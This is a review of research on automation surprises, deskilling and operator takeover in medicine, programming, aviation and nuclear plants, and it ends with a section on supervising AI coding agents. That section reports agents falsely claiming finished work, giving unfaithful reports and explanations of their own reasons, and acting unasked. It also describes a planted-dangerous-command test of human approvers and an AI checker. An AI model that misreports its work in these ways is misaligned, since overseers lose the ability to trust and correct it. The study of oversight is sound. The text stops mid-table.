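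Four centres in Poland introduced the AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared roughly three months before it was introduced with three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
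| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent was statistically significant and remained so after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. However, doctors also found fewer adenomas with the AI's help than they had before it arrived (last row of the table), although that smaller difference could be chance. Because the study was observational, a change in the patients or in working conditions could have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

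Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and performed 1,382 of the relevant colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they searched. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season might also have affected the results.

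Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time does not explain the fall, because such doctors' skills are unlikely to change much so quickly. They suggest that people used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. That would be more a change in habits than a loss of ability, and doctors might reverse it quickly.

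A Norwegian trial tested what happens once the AI has gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
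| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the study found that neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. This makes a lasting fall as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely for the experienced doctors, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The result is weaker evidence about doctors who rely heavily on AI, because the experienced group found no more polyps with AI than without it and may have paid it little attention.

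Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but last only while doctors keep using AI for other patients. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), is evidence against even a temporary effect. It analysed 4,712 patients at a centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms, and found that detection without AI did not decline over three years. Ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a small loss, but so far the evidence that AI makes experienced colonoscopists worse is weak.

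### Skills that never form

Beginners who use AI from the start have no earlier skill to fall back on. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these beginners may never develop the foundations they would need to take over. Most of the controlled evidence comes from programming.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

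The AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27 and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and had to solve them alone. Shen and Tamkin think solving those errors is probably how they learned.

How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal:

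| Way of using the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
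| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The first three ways preserved learning, and in all of them people tried to understand the answer. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the score. But these groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more capable or curious programmers may simply have asked better questions.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) helps distinguish skills that fade from skills that never form. In this study of 55 computing students, some could use ChatGPT and others could use only a conventional web search.

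| Average score | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Code they submitted | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |

Both groups forgot very little over the two days. The ChatGPT group had learned less to begin with.

People who can recall details of a program may still be unable to work on it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a takeover. In the study, 54 students built a website, either with a coding agent that edited their files or with a chatbot whose suggestions they had to adapt themselves. They then had to extend their own code without agents. The agent sped up the first task, but its users understood their code less well and were not prepared to extend it. Those who accepted its edits automatically tended to understand less.

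Results from longer courses are less discouraging. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming education with 1,069 participants. On average, AI made no significant difference to exam results, and plausible effects ranged from modest harm to moderate benefit. But three of the ten studies let students use AI in the exam, which significantly affected the results. Those three studies provide little evidence of what students could do if the AI failed.

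### What drivers think their cars can do

Most drivers of partly automated cars probably steer by hand often enough to keep the skill. They are more likely to be wrong about what the car can do.

In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published a survey of about 600 regular users of three driver-assistance systems. All three require the driver to watch the road, but 53 per cent of people using General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as did 42 per cent of those using Tesla's Autopilot and 12 per cent of those using Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

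These answers measure comfort, which is not quite the same as belief, since a driver may know that her car can't drive itself and still feel relaxed about letting it. The survey also can't show why the figures vary so much, because the systems attract different buyers and work differently (Super Cruise allows hands-free driving on some roads). Cars have also changed since 2022. Still, a driver who is comfortable treating her car as self-driving is unlikely to be ready to take over.

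Telling drivers about a system's limits may not be enough. In 2013, the psychologists Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems had 51 people drive a simulator three times over six weeks with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Limits that people had read about but never experienced tended to disappear from their mental models of the system, as Bainbridge's point about recall would predict. This is a safety problem because drivers rarely encounter the limits of a good system. Airline pilots with long experience of flight automation had similar gaps in their knowledge.

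### Which skills can operators afford to lose?

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody will need it again. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues this about programming in *How does AI impact skill formation?* He accepts that people learn less when AI writes their code, but points out that employers pay engineers to deliver working software. He adds that an engineer who learns less from each task may make up for it by completing more tasks.

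Someone who learns 75 per cent as much from each task has to complete a third more tasks to learn the same amount. Whether AI speeds people up that much depends on the setting. Maier and colleagues found a large productivity gain in laboratory experiments but no significant gain in companies or open-source projects. Their studies end in 2025, and AI agents have become much more capable since. But an engineer who hands over whole tasks may learn far less than 75 per cent from each, and Goedecke himself suspects that nothing really replaces working through the code by hand.

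In a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, AI raised adenoma detection whatever the doctor's skill level (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). Similarly, it may matter little that doctors do worse without the AI if it is always on. But the AI can miss an adenoma while apparently working normally, and then only the doctor can find it.

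A takeover requires a skill if the automation can fail while the work has to continue, and if nothing else can supply the skill in time. On that test, some skills matter much more than others:

| Skill | If the operator lacks it when the automation fails | Needed for a takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering a programming library's exact commands | She looks them up | No |
| Finding an error in code | She can't repair a failed service or judge a proposed repair | Yes |
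| Planning a whole flight by hand before departure | The aircraft waits on the ground | No |
| Knowing where the aircraft is and what comes next | It keeps moving while the crew work it out | Yes |
| Spotting an adenoma the AI has not marked | The patient goes home with it | Yes |

Shen and Tamkin make a similar distinction for programmers. They expect remembering syntax to matter less as AI improves, but think people who oversee AI-written code will still need to read it, find errors in it and understand the principles behind it. Their AI group did worst at finding errors.

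Employers cannot easily tell from everyday work whether people still have these skills. The students who used ChatGPT submitted better code than the others but remembered less about it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, similarly argues that two people can produce identical work with AI when one has used it to learn and the other to avoid practising, a difference that shows only when they have to work without it.

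## Which designs and training help people recover?

Designers can make recovery easier by changing what a machine shows and when it waits for the operator, and employers can help by changing what operators practise. Each remedy helps with only some steps of recovery. An alarm, for instance, alerts an operator to a failure, but she may still not know why it happened. Some remedies also take time or attention, and a few have made operators worse at parts of the job.

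### Showing where the machine is heading

A display that shows the machine's target, its mode and what it will do next lets the operator quickly find out the present state and check whether an action has worked. In the tank example, displaying the target and mode saved the operator an average of three and a half minutes.

Sherry, Polson and Feary (2001), in *Designing User-Interfaces for the Cockpit*, praise the green arc on an airliner's map, which marks where the aircraft will reach its new altitude. Suppose controllers tell the pilots to descend 12,000 feet before they cross a certain point. At 2,000 feet a minute, the descent takes six minutes, during which an aircraft flying at 300 knots covers 30 nautical miles. With the arc, the pilots can skip this arithmetic and see whether the arc falls before or beyond the point.

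On-screen prompts also help people choose and carry out the right action. Sherry and three colleagues analysed 102 tasks that pilots perform with the Boeing 777's flight computer, and 74 per cent required a memorised sequence of actions. So did 46 per cent of the tasks that came up less than once in 20 flights. Sherry and colleagues cite research suggesting that people complete a rarely used step less than half the time if they have to recall it without a prompt. Recovering from a failure is usually a rare task, so prompts probably help most there.

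These figures come from analysing tasks, not from testing whether pilots recover better. A display also helps only if people look at it and understand it, and the eye-tracking study found that Boeing 747 pilots often neither looked at nor understood the mode indications. A picture of the consequences, such as the green arc, is therefore probably more useful than another abbreviation.

### Making failure obvious

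Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. People's performance tends to decline gradually under strain, which can be an advantage, but a machine that declines gradually is hard to monitor. She also wanted automation to detect unusual movements in whatever it controls, so that it could report a fault while compensating for it. A warning that the autopilot was running out of control-wheel movement would have done this on the China Airlines 747 that went into a roll over the Pacific.

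In the heart-sound experiment, few participants mentioned the AI's gradual decline without prompting. This supports Bainbridge's advice only indirectly, because the experiment had no group whose AI failed suddenly.

People seem especially likely to accept a false sign that all is well. *What We Have Learned so Far About the Importance of MTO* (Bye, 2017) describes a test of a computerised procedure system at a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training centre. The system checked plant conditions and displayed a green tick for each condition that was met and a red cross for each that was not. When these checks gave wrong results, operators tended to accept a false tick but were more critical of a cross. The study was short and had few participants. A simple precaution would be to show the plant reading beside the tick so that the operator can compare them.

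Adding warnings can also do harm, because they annoy people during normal work. This is partly why the crew at Nagoya had no sound to alert them that the stabiliser was moving. Warnings also only help people notice a problem. The alarm on Air France 447 made the failure obvious at once, but the crew still did not work out what the aircraft was doing.

There is little evidence about how to help professionals deal with faults that automation hides. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes plans at Halden to study such faults with one operator at a time in a reactor simulator, and to test aids for handling them.

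### Transparency in a nuclear control room

Transparency is the degree to which the automation shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Its main purpose in recovery is to help the operator determine the system's current state and diagnose the fault.

"Transparent" has the opposite meaning in some branches of engineering, where it describes a system that its user never notices. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, point out that MCAS was transparent in this sense, because its developers deliberately made it work out of the pilots' sight.

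The most realistic tests of transparency are the three experiments in Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), which used licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator. The first two concerned small automatic devices that each handle one part of the plant, such as controllers that regulate pressure and interlocks that block unsafe actions. The transparent version showed each device's activity beside the component it controlled and had displays for examining the controllers in detail. The second experiment added spoken messages.

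In the third experiment, one automatic system ran the start-up of the whole plant. The transparent version had separate displays that listed the current step, past and coming actions, and any alerts. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, set out the results:

| Effect of transparency on | Devices for single components | Automation running the whole start-up |
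|---|---|---|
| Response to disturbances | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Noticing that the plant was straying from normal | Better | Worse |
| Completing the task | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better only with spoken explanations of what had failed and why | No difference |

The last row fits the evidence that diagnosis depends on knowing why a machine acts. In the second experiment, operators rated their own awareness higher when messages gave the cause of the automation's actions as well as describing them, but not when messages only described them. The operators may simply have felt better informed, though.

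The third experiment seems to be the 2009 start-up study at Halden. According to Bye, the transparent displays in that study improved operators' trust in the automation and their cooperation with it, but made them worse at detecting disturbances. The crews also checked plant information less often. They may have relied on the new displays instead of checking for themselves, or reading the displays may have taken time away from watching the plant.

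The results cannot separate these explanations, because the third experiment differed from the others in several ways: the automation did more, the crews mostly watched instead of operating, and the extra information was on separate screens. Jamieson and Skraaning add that the operators in the 2009 study were not used to automation that controlled a whole plant. I think designers should put information about the automation next to the equipment it concerns, and test whether any separate display draws attention away from the process.

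### Seventeen experiments on transparency

van de Merwe and colleagues searched for every controlled experiment on transparency in safety-critical work published between 2000 and early January 2021. They found 1,714 articles, of which 17 qualified. Overall, transparency tended to help. It seemed most useful when people were judging a machine's proposals or supervising a machine that they could take over from. Only two studies found that it increased workload, and in one of those the researchers put the increase down to extra text.

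This evidence on recovery is weaker than it appears, because only five of the 17 studies required participants to step in. In six others participants judged proposals, and in the remaining six they only watched. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other non-experts in the task. The choice of measure also affected results. In one study, transparency improved situation awareness when the researchers stopped the simulation and asked questions, but not when participants rated their own awareness.

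A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, described in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), was more positive. It covered both normal operation and automation failures, and found that transparency had a large effect on accuracy and a medium effect on speed. People also relied more on transparent automation, which helps when the machine is better than the person but can be dangerous when the machine is wrong.

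Several other experiments had similar results. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, people managing unmanned vehicles judged the machine's advice more accurately and quickly when they could see more of its reasoning, and reported less workload. Telling some participants to slow down and check the display whenever their trust was inappropriate did not improve their accuracy. Transparency can also help professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship navigators with an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their workload, according to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*.

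A few studies have found no benefit from transparency. *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* found no significant difference in how readily people accepted advice on separating aircraft. But it had only 16 participants, and it compared two ways of showing the automation's reasoning, so neither group worked without transparency. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* mentions a more worrying result, in which transparency made people less accurate because they became more inclined to agree with the machine.

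These studies are hard to combine because "transparency" can mean a battery symbol, a paragraph of reasons or a predicted route. Many designers follow a model with three levels of information: what the automation is doing, why, and the expected result. Skraaning and colleagues called the evidence for the model's predictions "not compelling" and found that researchers had put the same kind of information at different levels in different experiments.

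### When showing more did not help

Pharmer and colleagues tested two kinds of transparency with students who steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions. An aid recommended turns, some of which were wrong.

In the first experiment, the researchers told 72 students beforehand that the aid considered safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation. Under one of those rules, a ship normally turns right and passes behind the other ship. These students accepted 61 per cent of correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier study whose aid ignored the rules. They also followed wrong advice less often, 68 per cent of the time compared with 85. But the aid had changed as well as the instructions, and the comparison is between two separate studies, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

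In the second experiment, half of the 56 students saw the aid's confidence beside each recommendation. These students followed 61 per cent of the wrong recommendations and the others followed 51 per cent, but the difference was not significant.

The figures themselves may have been part of the trouble:

| Difficulty of the problem | Confidence displayed | Recommendations that were correct |
|---|---|---|
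| Low | 75–80% | 100% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% |
| High | 65–69% | 59% |

The aid's accuracy varied by 41 percentage points, but its stated confidence varied by no more than 15. A student who saw a confidence of 67 per cent on one problem and 76 per cent on another had little reason to treat the two differently. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about confidence figures that match an aid's real accuracy.

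In the US Army study *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 Army aviators do several computer tasks at once while automation took over some of the work based on an estimate of how busy they were. Transparent displays, which showed the automation's state and reasons, increased workload and made the aviators less efficient. The aviators understood the situation better and were better at predicting what would happen next when they used the plainer displays.

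The study used laboratory tasks rather than a flight simulator, and it tested routine handovers between person and machine. The result is still plausible, because this kind of automation steps in when people are busy, which is a bad time to give them more to read.

Vogl and colleagues recommend showing the extra information only in certain phases of work or when the operator asks for it. But letting people choose may not improve their decisions. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but did no better when they chose the level of transparency themselves than when it was fixed. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) propose that the system estimate the operator's state to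 decide what to explain and when. Their framework is for autonomous ships and still needs testing. It would also give the operator another automatic function to keep track of.

I think these results favour dividing the information by how often it changes. An operator can learn before starting work which data a machine uses and what it aims for. The display can then concentrate on what is different now, such as a new target or a sensor the machine has stopped using. (Explanations from AI agents raise further problems, which the next section covers.)

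### Leaving the choice with the operator

An operator who chooses the action has to understand the situation well enough to choose. Designers can ensure that she makes the choice by having the machine wait for her consent instead of going ahead unless she objects.

In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022) compared automation that asks for consent with automation that goes ahead by default, using three-person crews in simulated nuclear emergencies. People responded faster in only some tasks when the machine went ahead by default. This arrangement did not reliably reduce their workload, and they felt more rushed in some simpler tasks. Asking for consent therefore seems to delay responses in some tasks, which matters most when there are only seconds to act.

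The Army study gives stronger support for requiring the operator's consent before automation takes over a task. Aviators who could decide whether to hand over a task kept a better understanding during the change than those whose automation took over without their consent, and they relied on the automation more appropriately. The effect on understanding was larger than any effect of transparency in the study.

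Requiring human consent cannot help with a problem that the machine does not flag, such as the conflict that the air traffic highlighting left unmarked. Someone who approves hundreds of correct proposals may also stop reading them.

### Checking an interface by computer

Designers can look for mode errors before anyone uses a machine. They describe the machine as a set of states and rules. A program then searches for pairs of states that look the same to the user but respond differently to the same input.

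If the car's dashboard looks the same when cruise control is overridden as when it is off, the program reports the two states as a pair, because lifting the foot off the accelerator has a different effect in each. If the designer adds a light that comes on only when a speed is set, the two states look different and the program no longer reports them.

A person could find this pair unaided, but larger machines have too many combinations to check that way. Twenty on-off settings have 1,048,576 combinations, and checking one per second would take about 12 days nonstop. The program also has to follow sequences of inputs, because a state matters only if the user can reach it.

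In 2002, the computer scientist John Rushby described using such a program on the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. He gave it a simplified description of the autopilot and a description of how a pilot might plausibly think the autopilot works. The program found a sequence in which the aircraft would climb through its target altitude when the pilot expected it to level off. Crews had already run into this problem in a simulator study, so Rushby knew what kind of flaw to look for, and it is less clear how many unknown flaws the method would find.

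The method also depends on the description being accurate. If the designers leave out what happens when a sensor gives false readings, the program cannot find problems that involve false readings. The program also checks only whether the display differs between states, so a clean result means that a user could tell the states apart, but a driver may still never look at the light.

### Meeting failures during practice

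Operators who have never seen a machine fail tend to check it less. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested a remedy using the simulated life-support system described earlier. They told one group of participants that the diagnostic aid might be wrong, and let another group experience wrong diagnoses during training. The second group later checked more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis before accepting it, but still not all of them.

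Experiencing automation failures during training helps people notice them later. This fits the cruise-control study, in which drivers forgot limits they had read about but never encountered. The practice takes training time, and people who have seen a reliable machine fail may then waste effort checking correct answers. The training also has to include wrong advice, not just breakdowns, because people who have practised only with an aid that stops giving advice learn to watch for that and may miss advice that is wrong.

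Drivers rarely get any such training. Chelsea DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez compared two ways of preparing people to use cars that steer and control their own speed. One taught drivers which situations the system cannot handle, and the other taught them what they remain responsible for, such as watching the road. The researchers concluded in 2022 that drivers do not need to learn every limit.

Teaching drivers that they are responsible for watching the road makes sense because no list of limits can be complete, and a driver who is watching can respond to a hazard that nobody listed. But people find it hard to stay attentive when little happens, so a driver who knows she is responsible may still have stopped watching an hour later.

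### Regular work by hand

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. This maintains the skills they need to act and gives them a current picture of the process.

The US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert in January 2013 encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. There is some evidence that this would help. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues reported in 2010 that airline pilots' handling in a simulator was related to how much they had recently flown by hand. But pilots who choose to fly by hand may be better at it to begin with.

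Turning off the autopilot may not be enough to maintain pilots' skills, since the 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had more trouble with navigation and diagnosis than with handling the aircraft. An airline that wants to protect navigation and diagnosis skills would have to let pilots practise them too, for example by having them work out a descent themselves before looking at the computer's plan. Pilots can do some of this on a normal flight at little risk, but practice with false instrument readings belongs in a simulator.

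### Practising for surprises

Simulator training can become too predictable. In a 2013 study, Casner and colleagues gave airline pilots the same kinds of emergency both in the form familiar from training and unexpectedly. The pilots responded well and in similar ways to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely.

Varied, unpredictable practice seems to help. In a 2018 study, Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained two small groups of pilots to handle faults that made an aircraft hard to control. One group practised in a predictable way, while the other had varied scenarios and did not know what was coming. The second group did better in a later surprise test. Such training takes more scenarios and simulator time, and the study does not show how long the benefit lasts.

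However, instructors can't include every surprise in training. Bye describes a study at a nuclear plant's training simulator in which operators had only a few minutes to deal with a loss of cooling water to the plant's main pumps. The instructors expected them to succeed because the crews had trained for that event. But the researchers had also added a failed electrical panel, and none of the crews finished the required actions in time. The plant then introduced training for this kind of combination, but that may not prepare crews for other surprises.

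Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, describes an aviation accident in which the crew had no appropriate training, written guidance or documentation for the problem they faced, and were unlikely to have learned about it from experience. Such accidents are the strongest objection to relying on training, because crews can't rehearse a failure that no one has thought of.

Bainbridge accepted that unknown faults cannot be simulated, so she proposed teaching general strategies instead of specific responses. Trainees would practise solving problems with the facts they have, and would use simulators to practise events that the trainer knows about but they do not.

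The chemical plant experiment by Shepherd and colleagues supports teaching general strategies, since the group taught rules for narrowing down a cause did best on new faults. But the 747 pilots who reported practising puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. General strategies probably have to be practised on many different problems before people can use them on a new one.

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe suggest what pilots would need to know to reason this way. They asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which working automation did something unexpected, and 178 gave usable answers. When an aircraft overshot its turn towards the runway, 83 per cent gave explanations that were all acceptable. When one missed the altitude limits on a computer-planned descent, only 21 per cent did. The pilots' flying experience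 and the source of their automation training did not predict how well they explained the events.

Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching four things about every mode. For the automatic throttle on Turkish Airlines 1951, they would have been:

- what the mode controls: engine thrust
- what data it uses: height from the left radio altimeter
- what it is trying to achieve: idle thrust for touchdown
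- what it does next: keep the engines at idle, even if a pilot pushes the levers forward and lets go.

A pilot who knew these facts could have predicted what a false height would do, even if she had never heard of that failure. The manuals omitted the second fact, so the manufacturer would have had to supply it. Mauro and colleagues did not train anyone this way, so the benefit is still a prediction.

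The evidence for the remedies varies a good deal:

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showing target, mode and next action | Losing track of what the machine is set to do | Moderate, mostly from accidents and task analysis |
| Making failure obvious | Missing a failure | Indirect |
| Transparency about single components | Misreading or misdiagnosing a fault | Good, from two experiments with licensed crews |
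| Transparency about automation that runs the whole process | Missing or misdiagnosing a fault | Weak, with one sign of harm |
| Asking for the operator's consent | Losing understanding as the machine takes over | Mixed in emergencies, better for handovers |
| Checking the interface by computer | Confusing two states that look alike | Good for finding such states, unknown for preventing accidents |
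| Meeting failures in training | Checking too little | Moderate, from laboratory experiments |
| Teaching drivers their responsibilities | Treating the car as self-driving | Limited |
| Regular work by hand | Loss of skill | Limited, mostly correlations |
| Varied and unexpected practice | Poor response to an unfamiliar failure | Promising, from small studies |

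## Do these findings apply to AI agents?

Most of these remedies work only if someone can write down how the machine behaves. Engineers could list the conditions in which MCAS acted, and Rushby could describe an autopilot for his program to search. Nobody can do this for an AI agent. But the people who supervise agents have much the same job as Bainbridge's plant operators. They watch, approve, and step in when something goes wrong.

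Most of the evidence about AI agents comes from programmers who use coding agents, which write software and run commands on a computer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that software work made up nearly half of the agent activity on Anthropic's service for developers in early 2026.

### What is different about an agent

An autopilot has a fixed set of modes, but an agent's response depends on everything it has read since the task began, including instructions, files, web pages and its own earlier work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers in mid-2025. One said that an agent would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, then forget it hours later and make a different one. Another had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour of work,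 agents did things nobody had asked for. Developers can learn what an agent usually gets wrong, but they can't learn a rule that predicts what it will do next.

Engineers can also read an autopilot's rules in its software. An agent's behaviour comes mostly from training, so reading its code will not show why it deleted a file. A developer can ask the agent, as a pilot could not ask an autopilot, but the answer may be wrong. One developer in the interviews estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10 per cent of the time, and said it sounded very confident anyway. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning did not match what had caused their actions.

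Agents' reports of their work can be wrong too. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 41 per cent said agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. People sometimes believe such claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a participant relied on a comment in AI-written code that described something the code did not do. People who supervise agents therefore have to check the reports as well, as the tank operator would if her display were sometimes wrong.

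Agents also take more steps than a person can follow. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69 per cent of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, most stretches of uninterrupted work last less than a minute. But by January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 minutes about three months earlier.

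Some of the old problems remain. A coding agent's permission settings are modes in the ordinary sense. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it runs most commands. In auto mode, a second AI program checks commands and blocks risky ones. Users can also write rules that let certain commands run without asking. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules so that the second program checks those commands too, but the rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. As with the cruise control that is still on, someone who switches to manual mode to watch the agent more closely may end up with no check at all on some commands.

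Recovery is easier with a coding agent because a developer who stops it usually has time to think and can go back to an earlier version of the code. Some of the developers interviewed said that correcting an agent halfway through a task seldom worked, so they stopped it, rewrote their instructions and started again. A pilot can't do this, and neither can a developer whose agent is working on a live system.

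### Do people read what they approve?

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If only one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 per cent of them. A better test is to plant a request that people ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. It also ran the same commands past the automatic check used in auto mode. Anthropic published most of these figures, and the rest follow by subtraction:

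| | AI check blocked the command | AI check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the AI check caught 89.0 per cent. Using both would have caught 89.6 per cent, so adding human review to the AI check would have raised the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

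Anthropic published the study to support a change to its own product. The testers also had little at stake, because they worked in a test environment and not on their own code. It is reasonable to be less careful in those conditions, so developers working on their own projects would probably block more than 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss. Testers blocked about 17 per cent early on, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This resembles the complacency that Parasuraman and his colleagues found in their 1993 experiment. However, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

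People do push back on some things. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, perhaps because a plan gives them something to think about and a single command often does not. (Rejecting a plan may only mean preferring another approach.)

Experienced users also supervise differently from new ones. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The interruptions are evidence that experienced users are still watching. However, they don't show that users interrupt at the right moments, and an agent that works without pausing for approval gives them more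 opportunities to interrupt.

### What developers check instead

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent work. They reviewed the results afterwards and often took shortcuts. If the plan looked good, they assumed the agent had followed it. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and they skimmed the agent's summaries.

The developers also tended to trust agents more with unfamiliar work, where they were least able to judge the output. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language that developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit".

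These shortcuts save a lot of time and may be sensible for small tasks. But an agent often writes the plan, the code, the tests and the summary, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the work is correct, as it was between the three navigation units at Sydney. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes visible failures, which make the checks fail, from silent defects, which pass them, so a developer who relies on tests alone will miss the silent defects.

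Reading the code carefully doesn't reveal what the agent did while writing it. An agent can delete a database or send a password to a website without leaving any trace in the finished code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, about half the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced. Of these, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. The difference was not significant. Only 20 per cent of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, although someone would need a log to work out what had gone wrong.

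Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy use could lead people both to hear of more problems and to approve more actions.

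Both studies rely on what developers say they do. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the researchers' company, and most gave their agents small tasks. The survey researchers did not aim for a representative sample and discarded about two-thirds of the responses, mostly because people had answered too quickly.

The interviews also suggest that taking over from an agent is hard. One developer wanted to change something as small as a font size and spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code first. The students who built a website with an agent had similar trouble when they had to extend it without one.

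### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who mostly approves an agent's work gets less practice at weighing evidence and solving problems, so these skills fade. The person then approves more readily and judges explanations by how fluent they sound. If a company trains its agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce explanations that are easy to accept, which makes later oversight worse.

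The evidence for each part of this argument differs a good deal:

| Claim | Main evidence | Does it concern agents? |
|---|---|---|
| People stop reading requests | Approval records, users' own accounts and Anthropic's experiment | Yes |
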